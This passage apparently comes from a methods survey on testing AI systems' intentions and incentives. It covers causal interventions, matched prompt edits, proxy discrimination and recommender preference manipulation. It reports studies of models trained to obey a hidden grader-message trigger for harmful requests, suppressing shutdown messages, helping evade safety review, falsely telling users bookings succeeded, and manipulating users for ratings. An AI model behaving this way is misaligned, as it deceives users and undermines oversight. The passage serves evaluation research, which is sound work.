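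| Intervention | Ordinary policy | Path-specific policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | barges, then short path: 10 | long path: 1 |
| Start the person in the river | short path: 10 | short path: 10 |
| Hold him on the path, unannounced | keeps barging: 0 | long path: 1 |
| Make barging ineffective and retrain | long path: 1 | long path: 1 |
| Guarantee the outcome the policy produces and retrain | short path at once: 10 | long path: 1 |

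Both policies act differently when the person starts in the river, so both respond to his position and this test doesn't distinguish them. Farquhar and colleagues observed the same response when they gave their agents a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. The path-specific agent sometimes shoved the person in by accident, then chose the short path because he was already in the river. Its average ordinary return was 1.43, compared with 1 for an agent that never acted at random.

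Holding the person on the path distinguishes the two policies, but only if the tester measures return. The path-specific policy loses nothing, while the ordinary policy loses all 10 points, so its whole return depended on moving him. Neither policy has to be retrained for this test.

The ordinary policy's behavior, however, hardly changes. It still barges when a person is in the way, because it has no information that barging no longer works. If the tester compares only its choices with and without the clamp, she finds no difference and may conclude that the policy wasn't barging in order to move him, which is a false negative. The fall in return shows that the policy gained from moving him, but not that it intended to, since a policy that barged purely out of habit would lose the same 10 points.

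Retraining in an environment where barging no longer moves the person helps show why training favoured barging. The same training process now produces a policy that takes the long path, which supports the claim that training had favoured barging because it moved the person, and not because of some other feature of the shove. The reward should include a small penalty for delay, so that taking the long path directly scores higher than shoving first to no effect. It also matters whether retraining starts from scratch, since the existing parameters may preserve the habit of barging. Either way, the original policy still barges, so the developer can't cite the retrained policy's good behaviour as evidence that the original is safe.

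A system behaviourally intends an outcome if it would change its policy if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. To test the ordinary policy, the tester arranges that the person starts on the path but falls into the river as the agent sets off, whatever the agent does. After retraining, the policy skips the shove and takes the short path at once, again provided that delay reduces its reward, so the original system behaviourally intended to put him in the river. To test the path-specific policy, the tester guarantees that he stays on the path. The policy's behaviour stays the same, so the system did not behaviourally intend to keep him there.

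The tester has to use a different guarantee for each policy. If she made the person fall in both cases, and the designer's default course included the fall, the path-specific system would also switch to the short path. It would be responding to changed circumstances as the designer intended, but the two systems would look alike.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In the river problem, anyone can work out the best policy by hand. The video game CoinRun is harder because the policy is a neural network, and nobody knows in advance what it has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

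Langosco and colleagues found that varying the coin's position during training made agents much more likely to go for it, even when only 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

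Ward and colleagues conclude that only the agent with varied training intended to get the coin, treating a coin placed directly in front of an agent as practically guaranteed. They caution that these agents may not fit the formal definition, which describes a system that responds optimally to every intervention, and that nobody checked whether the coin was one of several reasons for the other agent to run to the end. Their conclusion also assumes that the experimenters and the agent share a causal model of the game, and that the experimenters can make enough different interventions to reveal the agent's reasons.

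Details of the experiments raise some doubts. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random reachable places, so the agent usually still had to go and get it. They also froze the networks during the tests, so the experiment directly measures whether the policy responds to the coin's position, which is a weaker claim than one about intention. In their training levels, touching the coin ended the episode. If the tests worked the same way, an agent that touched the coin could not run on to the end of the level, whatever its goal was.

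Applying the definition to the training process, as Kenton and colleagues would, may reverse the verdict. The coin was the only source of reward. If the agent had received the reward whatever it did, training would not have favoured running right and would presumably have produced some other policy. By that standard, the training process aimed at the coin but produced a policy that aims at the end of the level.

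Raw success rates can mislead here too, because an agent running right will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent, trained only on coins at the end, got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A third agent, which continued to learn in the changed levels without reward information, reached 65.42%. It therefore beat the baseline by 9.92 percentage points, while the standard agent beat it by 3.63. Langosco and colleagues used a similar correction, counting how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents did slightly better than that, so the coin had some influence on their behavior.

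"Running to the end" is only one description of what the agents did. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that what it means for an agent to intend something, such as eating cheese, is open to negotiation. A further intervention can sometimes decide between descriptions. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether their agent was going right or going to the wall. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. Yet the part of the network that predicts reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so the agent's reward predictions and its actions favoured different outcomes.

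### Checking the clamp

All these tests assume that the intervention changed what the tester meant to change and nothing else. Kenton and colleagues advise testers to use only variables they know how to measure and set, and to make sure that no value of one variable rules out a value of another. A model of the river problem breaks the second rule if it has one variable for the person's position and another for whether the short path is clear. A tester could then set the person to be on the path and the path to be clear at the same time, and could learn very little from what the policy did in that situation.

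A tester can check the clamp by using it to hold the variable at exactly the values it would have taken anyway. For a frozen policy, nothing should change. For example, if the ordinary policy shoves the person into the river and the clamp then keeps him there, the return should still be 10. If it isn't, the clamp has disturbed something else. The tester can also run the policy with and without the clamp, using the same random numbers, and check that everything before the clamp takes hold is identical.

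Clamps written in words are especially likely to change more than the variable they are meant to fix. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive when Ward and colleagues asked it to. When they added that the user already knew how to make it, and named the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it read the added sentence. Alternatively, the sentence may have changed how GPT-4 balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than fix what the user knew.

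A control sentence can catch some of these errors. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", it stopped hinting once the user had said the word but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. Mentioning a fruit was not enough to stop it, so it probably stopped because the user had already said "banana", not because of the extra words. For the explosive, a comparable control would name it without claiming that the user knew how to make it.

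Some experimenters intervene inside the network instead, overwriting the internal activity that represents a variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines how this can put a network into states that its normal inputs never produce. The network may then give the expected output through a route that is inactive in ordinary use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how often this happens, and describes a test for it that adds pathways to a trained model. These pathways have no effect when the model runs on the benchmark prompts, so the experimenters know which interventions give misleading results and can score methods for detecting them.

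*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) takes two precautions that would also suit clamps on the environment. It reports how far each intervention moved the network from its natural states, and it repeats the intervention in different contexts, including three sets of prompts and five depths in the network. Where an intervention went beyond the natural range, the paper interprets only the order of the effects, not their size. Brown and Young also varied the context in their maze experiments, testing each training pipeline in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

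A person who never moves when shoved is also outside a policy's normal experience. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes states that a different agent could have reached in the same environment from states that arise only if someone modifies the environment. A person in the river is a state of the first kind, because any agent that barges can put him there, while an immovable person requires a modification. The paper recommends choosing the kind and size of such modifications to match the variation expected in deployment.

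An intervention may lower return just by putting the policy in an unfamiliar state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found that trained game-playing agents failed to adapt even to simpler versions of their games. A fall from 10 to 0 therefore isn't proof that the policy depended on moving the person. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) deals with this problem by testing an agent's basic capabilities before changing its environment. A tester can also score the suspected behaviour directly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* used a separate score, not used in training, for whether a simulated mouse reached the corner, to distinguish a mouse that was heading for the wrong place from one that was lost. In the river problem, a tester would count shoves. A policy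 that keeps shoving an immovable person is still doing what used to earn reward, while one that wanders about may only be failing because the state is unfamiliar.

The experimenter could make the clamp more natural by giving the person a railing to hold. But if the policy can observe the railing, it may take the long path because of it, and then the policy could detect the clamp.

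## Testing by changing what the policy observes

A visible railing changes what the policy observes, and a tester can also use such changes alone as a test. She gives the policy two inputs that differ only in the protected variable, such as a picture of the river with the person on the path and the same picture with him in the water, and compares the actions it chooses. This test takes the least work of any available, because she doesn't have to retrain the policy, build a world in which nobody can be pushed, or carry out the actions.

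The comparison shows whether the policy responds to the variable, which is only one of the four claims a tester might want to check. The test is directly relevant to requirements about response, such as rules against discrimination. For other requirements, it is mainly useful for finding which input feature triggers a worrying action, so that a more demanding test can clamp the right variable.

### Matched pairs and irrelevant edits

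One way to test whether a language model's diagnoses depend on the patient's gender is to swap the gender words in a set of case descriptions and count how many answers change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam cases, and 14.9% of the answers changed. They then kept the gender the same and reworded one sentence of each case without changing its meaning. This changed 14.1% of the answers, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rate for the gender swap.

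Editing a text to change a protected variable, such as swapping "he" for "she" to change a patient's gender, also changes the wording, and language models are sensitive to wording. The tester therefore needs a third version of each case, with an edit of about the same size that should make no difference to the answer. When Yang and colleagues asked a small Llama model whether patients could look after themselves at home, rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of the answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%.

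She also needs several responses to each version, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. She still needs the irrelevant edit. Yang and colleagues reanalysed a published study of medical triage, which had found that models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than resampling the unchanged prompt, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when they used paraphrases as the comparison. Across five ways of measuring the change, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and none of the 5 involved gender.

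A comparison this strict could miss real effects, so the study included a case where the right result was obvious. When the patient's gender was swapped and the models were asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%.

A count of changed answers can miss a bias. Suppose rewording loan applications changes 14% of a bank's decisions, half from yes to no and half from no to yes, while changing the applicant from a man to a woman turns 14% of decisions from yes to no. The counts are the same, but only the second edit lowers applicants' chances on average. The tester should therefore record the direction of each change, and use the model's probabilities if they are available. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Making the subject female reduced the odds of "professor"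 by about 40%, but it changed barely more answers than rewording did, because the model was usually far too confident for a shift of that size to change its answer.

They also concede that some of their paraphrases may have altered the meaning, which would make real effects harder to detect. A null result here means the effect of gender is no larger than the effect of rewording. Whether that is good enough depends on the requirement. A patient who would have received a different diagnosis as a man might reasonably object, even if rewording would also have changed it.

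### Why proxies defeat a single flip

In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a regulator who has to decide whether a bank's lending system discriminates. She can run the system on any input, but she can't look inside it. The bank has to tell her which data it collects, which inputs it gives the system and how it computes those inputs. She may allow variables such as salary, which are correlated with sensitive variables such as gender, if the bank shows that it needs them.

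Under this definition, the system is fair if changing an applicant's sensitive variables while holding the allowed inputs fixed never changes the decision. This must hold for each applicant, so equal approval rates aren't enough. To apply the definition to a language model that samples its answers, a tester would have to use the same random numbers for the original and changed versions of each applicant.

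The regulator can't check every possible applicant. A system with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of them, and Chockler and Halpern prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is very unlikely to exist. But for any one applicant she only has to try the few combinations of sensitive variables, so she can check a large sample of real people. She can also rerun the system on the declared inputs to see whether she gets the bank's actual decision. If she doesn't, the bank may be using an input it hasn't declared.

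If flipping the protected variable changes the decision, the system depends on that variable. Chockler and Halpern cite an experiment on Google's job ads in which simulated users who gave their gender as male saw ads promising large salaries more often than those who gave it as female. If both groups had seen the same ads, the experiment would have proved much less, because the system could still have inferred gender from the web pages people visit.

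Their main example of such a proxy involves religion. Suppose the bank's system uses social media to see which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. A person's religion affects which holidays they celebrate, but when the regulator changes the religion entry in the applicant's file, the posts and the decision stay the same. The system therefore passes the test however much weight it gives to the holidays. The religion of the applicant's parents would be an even harder proxy to deal with, because it would stay the same even if the applicant really converted.

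A dishonest bank could also hide gender inside an allowed variable. It gets permission to use salary, converts every salary into its own units, and replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. When the regulator changes the applicant's gender, she holds the allowed salary fixed, including its last digit, so the system could base its decisions entirely on gender and still pass the test.

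To catch this, the regulator has to know how the bank computes its inputs. To catch the holidays, she has to examine data about the applicants. Chockler and Halpern ask whether the disallowed inputs Y reveal anything about the sensitive variables X that the allowed inputs A don't already reveal. In simplified form, the system has no disallowed proxies if

|P(X = x | A = a) − P(X = x | Y = y, A = a)| / sd(X) < ε

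for every combination of values with enough applicants to judge, where sd is the standard deviation and ε is a threshold the regulator chooses. Suppose nothing is allowed, half of all applicants are women, and 80% of those with a certain shopping history are women. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the shopping history scores 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which would fail any reasonable threshold.

The regulator has to check inputs in combination as well as singly. Suppose men and women are equally likely to own pets, but pet ownership correlates with salary only among men. Then she can't infer anything about gender from pet ownership alone, but she can if she also knows the salary. A bank with better machine learning than the regulator might exploit combinations that she can't find, and Chockler and Halpern leave that problem open. The check also shows only that a proxy is available. She would have to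 change the proxy and see whether the decision changes to find out whether the system uses it.

Holding allowed inputs fixed can produce false alarms too. In another of their examples, every woman has a low salary and low impulsivity, and every man has a high salary and high impulsivity. The system approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everybody. If salary is an allowed variable, the regulator changes a woman into a man while keeping the salary low. Impulsivity becomes high, the system rejects the application, and the system therefore counts as unfair under the definition. But it rejects only men with low salaries, and there are none in this model. The same difficulty arises in the river problem with a person who cannot be moved by a shove.

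A recommender system that never receives its users' opinions can infer them from what they have clicked. Editing the word "conservative" in a user's profile leaves those clicks unchanged. If the user is simulated, the tester can instead change the user's opinions before the simulator generates the clicks, so that the clicks change too. This handles proxies that are effects of the user's opinions, but proxies that are causes of them, such as the region where the user grew up, would still need separate edits.

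### Telling a language model that an outcome is certain

In 2024, Ward and colleagues used edited prompts for the more ambitious purpose of inferring what GPT-4 intended, in demonstrations such as the one with the ambulance already on its way.

Ward and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect an intended means. In the game where GPT-4 had to get a user to say "banana", they told it to write out its reasoning and that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 began by hinting at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user said "monkey", it moved on to "banana", so by the definition it had intended to get the user to say "monkey". Because the prompt spelled out both the goal and the step, this result is better evidence about whether the test works than about GPT-4.

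The evidence is thin by the standards of later work. Ward and colleagues show one exchange per prompt, and only the banana game has an irrelevant edit for comparison, in which the user says "apple". As a comparison for the ambulance prompt, a tester could add "My sister is already on her way", which also means that someone is coming but doesn't guarantee medical help.

Applied naively to the translation request, the definition implies that GPT-4 meant to teach the user to make an explosive. The sentence added to the prompt both named the explosive and claimed that the user already knew how to make it, so the test needs two controls. One would name the explosive without claiming any knowledge, and the other would say "I already know how to make this" without naming it. If GPT-4 refused only when the prompt contained the name, its refusal would not be evidence that it had meant to teach anyone.

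### Searching for the cause of a behaviour

In the tests described so far, the tester knows which variable to change. Often, though, she has only a strange response and doesn't know what caused it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, an automated system that looks for the cause by editing the prompt.

CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. A second language model, the investigator, picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. For each behaviour, it writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it. The question then stays fixed so that nobody can redefine the behaviour to suit the results. The investigator then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, CHIVE collects 30 new responses, and another model answers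 the fixed question for each. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function, randomNum, with two parameters named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returned numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. It had apparently relied on the parameter names instead of working through the arithmetic. In another case, CHIVE found that a model had helped an employee evade safety review and legal oversight because it had been instructed to be "direct, honest, and bold".

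Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moves by at most 15. They discard edits with effects in between. They also have an agent redo each edit from a short description, to check that the effect doesn't depend on the exact wording. For Gemma, 1,433 of 1,637 claims about the effect of an edit passed this check. They then excluded 139 of these because the edit had changed more than one thing, leaving 1,294.

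They treat only the measured effects as established. An explanation can be convincing and still miss an important cause, since the investigator tests only the causes it proposes. The 30% threshold also excludes rare behaviour, which may be the most important kind for a protected variable. But an investigation costs only about $2, so a developer could afford thousands.

Predicting the effect of an edit without running it would take even less effort. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predicting model three tools for reading another model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) had more success by training Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour, using some data produced with CHIVE's method. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the trained model averaged 0.907 at detecting problems such as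 answers that had shifted towards the user's stated opinion, compared with 0.828 for a stronger model that read only the transcripts. Such predictions may be valuable where nobody can write a clean edit, but a tester who can run the edit should do that instead.

A test can also change many features at once. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) placed 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces where they could do something their users wouldn't approve of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the AI down. They varied 12 features of each workplace independently and at random, and estimated each feature's effect from over 600,000 responses. Six of the features were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals, such as whether people would review the model's actions. The other six included the date, the amount of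 irrelevant text and the names of some formatting tags.

This design measures each effect against many different backgrounds and already includes irrelevant edits. The two groups of features explained the models' behaviour about equally well. A model's misbehaviour can therefore depend heavily on features that have nothing to do with strategy, and a tester who varies only the threat of shutdown will measure only a small part of what affects it. The result doesn't show that the strategic features mattered no more than the date, because the non-strategic group also included explicit instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, which had one of the largest effects.

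Järviniemi and colleagues also warn against a mistake that is easy to make when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a tester writes a scenario in which the model faces replacement, and it behaves well. She adjusts the scenario until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat of replacement, and the misbehaviour stops. This is weak evidence of self-preservation, because she chose that exact scenario for producing misbehaviour, and almost any change would probably have reduced the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues limited this problem by judging each adjustment on randomly chosen versions of the scenario, with and without the threat.

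### A message from a supposed grader

A tester who knows which passage of a prompt triggers a behaviour still has to find out what about the passage matters. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, were unusually well placed to do this because they had trained the behaviour themselves. They rewarded the model gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests when the prompt opened with a message from a supposed grader, and for refusing them otherwise. In the message, a man called John claimed to be one of the people who score the model's answers, said he gave low scores to hedging, and asked the model to keep the conversation secret.

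Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to a separate set of 313 test requests, with or without the message. After training, it gave harmful answers to 96% of them with the message and under 1% without it. This comparison shows that the model responds to the message, but not whether it responds to the name John, to certain words, to the claim that someone is scoring it, or simply to an odd opening paragraph. So Khursheed and colleagues tried five variants.

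| Variant of the message | What it changes | What a fall in harmful answers would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Different name | John becomes Maria | the model relies on the name |
| Paraphrase | the wording, but not the meaning | it relies on particular words |
| Off duty | adds that John isn't scoring this conversation | it relies on being scored now |
| Two negations | deny John's claims in nearly the same words | it relies on what the message means |

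The trained behaviour carried over to similar messages, including the paraphrase, but less to messages that denied the claims. This suggests that the model responds at least partly to the meaning. If it had learned to look for certain words, the paraphrase should have stopped the behaviour and the negations should have made little difference. The model's written reasoning also supports this interpretation, because before 94% of the harmful answers it included the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply.

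The off-duty variant comes closest to testing whether the model complies to get a high score, since John keeps his job and preferences but has no score to give. It isn't conclusive, because a model that kept complying might still have predicted a score despite what John said.

None of the five variants changes what John rewards, and none removes only his request for secrecy. A tester could have John say that he gives low scores to reckless answers and high scores to cautious ones. A model that had learned to do whatever the grader rewards should then refuse harmful requests, while a model that had learned to answer in full whenever a grader appears would still answer them.

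## Testing whether a policy gains by changing user preferences

Editing a user's profile can show that a recommender responds to what the user wants, but not whether it gains by changing what the user wants. Because that change happens in the user after the recommendation, the tester has to follow users over time and compare what they did with what they would have done if their preferences had developed differently.

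*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a recommender that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. At first each one is worth −100 to him. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and after that each is worth 100. Showing him three in a row gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, a system trained to maximise the total value of his reactions over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

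To test this recommender, the tester first measures Bob's preferences, either by using a model of him or by asking him. She chooses a default course for those preferences, such as the ones he would have kept if the recommender had left him alone. She runs the recommender with his preferences free to change and records what it shows him. She then replays the same recommendations and scores them as if his preferences had followed the default course.

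In the replay, the three conspiracy theories are worth −300. The gain through Bob's preferences is therefore 100 − (−300) = 400, the difference between the two runs. The distance between his final preferences and the default measures the recommender's influence on him. The tester can also do a run in which Bob's preferences stay on the default course but the recommender makes new choices, to see whether it stops recommending conspiracy theories when his preferences don't shift towards them.

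The result depends on the length of the test. After one step the gain is 0, because Bob's preferences haven't had time to change. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait attracts clicks immediately but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a long test would show a loss that a short one missed.

### A simulated population of readers

Farquhar and colleagues applied these ideas to a simulated news site that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built for *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. The site has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation draws some users, with loyal types more likely to appear, and a recommender picks an article for each. The chance of a click depends on how interested that type of user is in that type of article. Clicks make users more loyal. Users also become slightly more interested in the type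 of article they see, even if they don't click. The simulation adds 0.003 to their interest score for that type, then rescales their scores, so their interest in the other types falls.

Twenty small neural networks learn to make recommendations, each for its own copy of the population. Every 10 steps, a procedure called population-based training replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. Each network learns only from its current clicks. But a network whose readers have become more predictable gets more clicks, so the procedure is more likely to copy it.

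Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as the protected variable. They left loyalty unprotected, since a site may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service. They then used a path-specific objective, which ignores reward that comes through the protected variable, to decide which networks to copy. Each network's score became the clicks it would have received if interests had followed a default course, which they set in three ways:

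| Default course | How interests develop |
|---|---|
| Fixed | they stay at their starting values |
| Random recommendations | they change as they would if a simulated site chose articles at random |
| Assumed trend | each type's favourite kind of article becomes slightly more popular at every step |

Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 different random seeds. Drift, measured by the angle between readers' starting interests and their current ones, was lower under all three defaults than under the ordinary score. The three worked about equally well, though random recommendations did slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty shifted about as fast as before, as intended. Computing the new score added less than 15% to the training time.

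Interests still drifted, but they also drifted when a policy that learned nothing recommended articles at random, because these readers always become more interested in what they see. Drift alone therefore doesn't show that a recommender uses readers' interests as a means to an end. Faster drift doesn't show this either, because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often and so changes their interests faster, whatever its incentives.

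Even a positive gain would be ambiguous. A network that shows readers their favourite topic makes them like it more, and presumably gets extra clicks as a result, whether or not its training favoured changing their interests. Comparing the training runs helps to separate the two cases. The drift that disappears when the score ignores changes in interests is a reasonable estimate of how much drift the selection of networks added. This estimate describes the training process, so each finished network would still need its own replay test.

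### How the training algorithm changes the result

Krueger and colleagues built the simulation to show that population-based training can make a recommender change its users more. Under this training, networks became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users drifted faster. A single type of user typically dominated the site within a few hundred steps. Because accuracy itself causes drift, they also compared networks at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it, so only fairly capable recommenders seem to have exploited the opportunity to gain by changing their users.

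The news site has many moving parts. Their minimal test for supposedly myopic learners is simpler, a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next, so a myopic agent should always defect. An agent that cooperates is like a recommender that gives up clicks now to change its users' preferences.

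Agents trained by an ordinary algorithm almost always defected. Under population-based training they often cooperated, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent. One cause is that the procedure scores agents after several steps, when those that cooperated earlier are already benefiting. But agents also cooperated when the procedure copied them after every step. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, and the procedure copies it over one of the others. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original earns −1/2 and is now the worst in the population, so the procedure replaces it with another defector. From then on both defectors earn −1/2, so the procedure replaces them with cooperators.

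Another algorithm, Q-learning, failed even without a population. It estimates the value of each action by averaging past rewards. An agent that tends to repeat its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −1/2. Cooperating can then look as good as defecting. The agent cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the experimenters chose its first memory and starting state to encourage cooperation.

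Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. It moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to the next agent to arrive. Context swapping nearly eliminated cooperation in the minimal test, except in populations of 10 with copying at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping networks between copies of the population failed on the news site. When Farquhar and colleagues tried it, readers' interests drifted more slowly at first because the networks were learning more slowly, so a short test would have suggested that swapping worked. But the networks eventually became more accurate, and readers' interests drifted more than they did without swapping. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each network returns to the same readers after a fixed number of steps, which weakens the incentive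 to change them but doesn't remove it. The copies of the population also become less alike, so a network keeps meeting readers with different histories.

### Estimating preferences from clicks

In a simulation, the tester can look up what every user wants, but a company sees only what it offered people and what they chose. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using those records to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone deploys it.

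The method trains a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from their history. Nobody can check these estimates directly, so the method assumes a rule for how preferences lead to choices, uses it to predict what the user will pick from the next list, and trains the network on what the user actually picked. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the method has it offer a list to a simulated user, samples a choice using the network and the rule, adds the list and the choice to the history, and repeats.

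Their measure of unwanted change is close to the gain through preferences. It is the value of the items users chose, judged by the preferences users had developed when they chose them, minus the value of the same items under default preferences. It probably overstates the gain somewhat, because someone with the default preferences might have picked something better from the same list.

They tested the method on simulated users, so the true preferences were known. In the table below, the default is how preferences would have developed under random recommendations.

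| Recommender | Value under actual preferences | Value under default preferences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the present step | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The recommender that planned ahead had the most engaged users, but the items they chose would have had negative value for them if their preferences had followed the default course. The short-sighted recommender also gained 3.70, although its objective did not reward preparing users for later steps. The penalised recommender also had to serve users' initial and default preferences, and it lost about 30% of the engagement.

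When Carroll and colleagues used preferences estimated from clicks, the recommenders ranked in the same order, but the sizes of the differences changed. The estimated difference was 3.53 for the recommender that planned ahead, less than half the true figure, and 1.54 for the penalised one, about twice the true figure. A company could use such estimates to choose between two recommenders, but it would be rash to declare a recommender safe just because its estimate fell below some threshold.

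Real users may be harder to model. Carroll and colleagues designed simulated users whose choices became more predictable at certain preferences, so that a policy would gain by moving users toward those preferences. They also had to assume a rule connecting preferences to choices. Their estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed rule was wrong, and poorer predictions of users' choices gave some warning of the mistake.

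### Assistants trained on users' reactions

A chatbot trained on user approval can have the same incentive as a recommender. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a temptation such as drugs, and a few of them rewarded the model for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. The researchers found this difference by comparing user profiles that differed only in character traits.

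Tests that average over users could easily miss this. If 2% of users move by one point on a preference scale and nobody else moves, the average drift is 0.02 points. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity showed no change in this model. A tester should look at the users who changed most as well as the average, and check whether the policy treats those users differently from the rest.

The matched profiles show that the model responds to a trait, but each conversation had only one exchange, so they don't show that the model gains by changing users. Another setting comes closer to showing this. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, and the assistant's advice affected their decision. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The trained assistant left out the drawbacks and made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams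 and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but it would suit a clamp. A tester could hold the user's decision at what it would have been after neutral advice, replay the conversation and see how much the rating falls.

Their booking assistant shows why such tests need repeating after every fix. Its booking tool always failed, and the assistant learned to tell users that their bookings had succeeded. When the experimenters filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, it mostly stopped lying and began to earn its ratings by talking users out of wanting the trip, for example by mentioning the weather.

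Those users were simulated, but Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained versions of Meta's chatbot to produce messages that users would mark with a heart, then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

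This experiment measures the total effect of the new policy on hearts. Users may have preferred its messages from the start, or come to like that kind of message after seeing many of them. Only the second would be a gain from changing preferences. The goodbyes suggest another explanation, that the model gained hearts at a moment when people give them anyway.

A live test could separate these effects by comparing groups of users instead of using a clamp. Suppose one group has used the new assistant for two months while another has used the old one. The company then gives both groups the new assistant and clears its memory of earlier conversations. If the first group gives more hearts, the extra hearts come from changes in the users, because both groups now have the same assistant and differ only in their histories. The analysis would have to include people who stopped using the assistant during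 the two months. Otherwise, a policy that drove away its critics would appear to have won them over, much as one type of user came to dominate Krueger and colleagues' site.

Large companies already run experiments big enough for this. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one that randomly divided Netflix users into eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of other recommendations. The experiment was designed to measure how recommendations affect viewing. Returning all the groups to the same recommendations afterwards would show whether their tastes had also changed.

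### Measuring change in people

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured people's preferences directly. They asked participants to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned each participant to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

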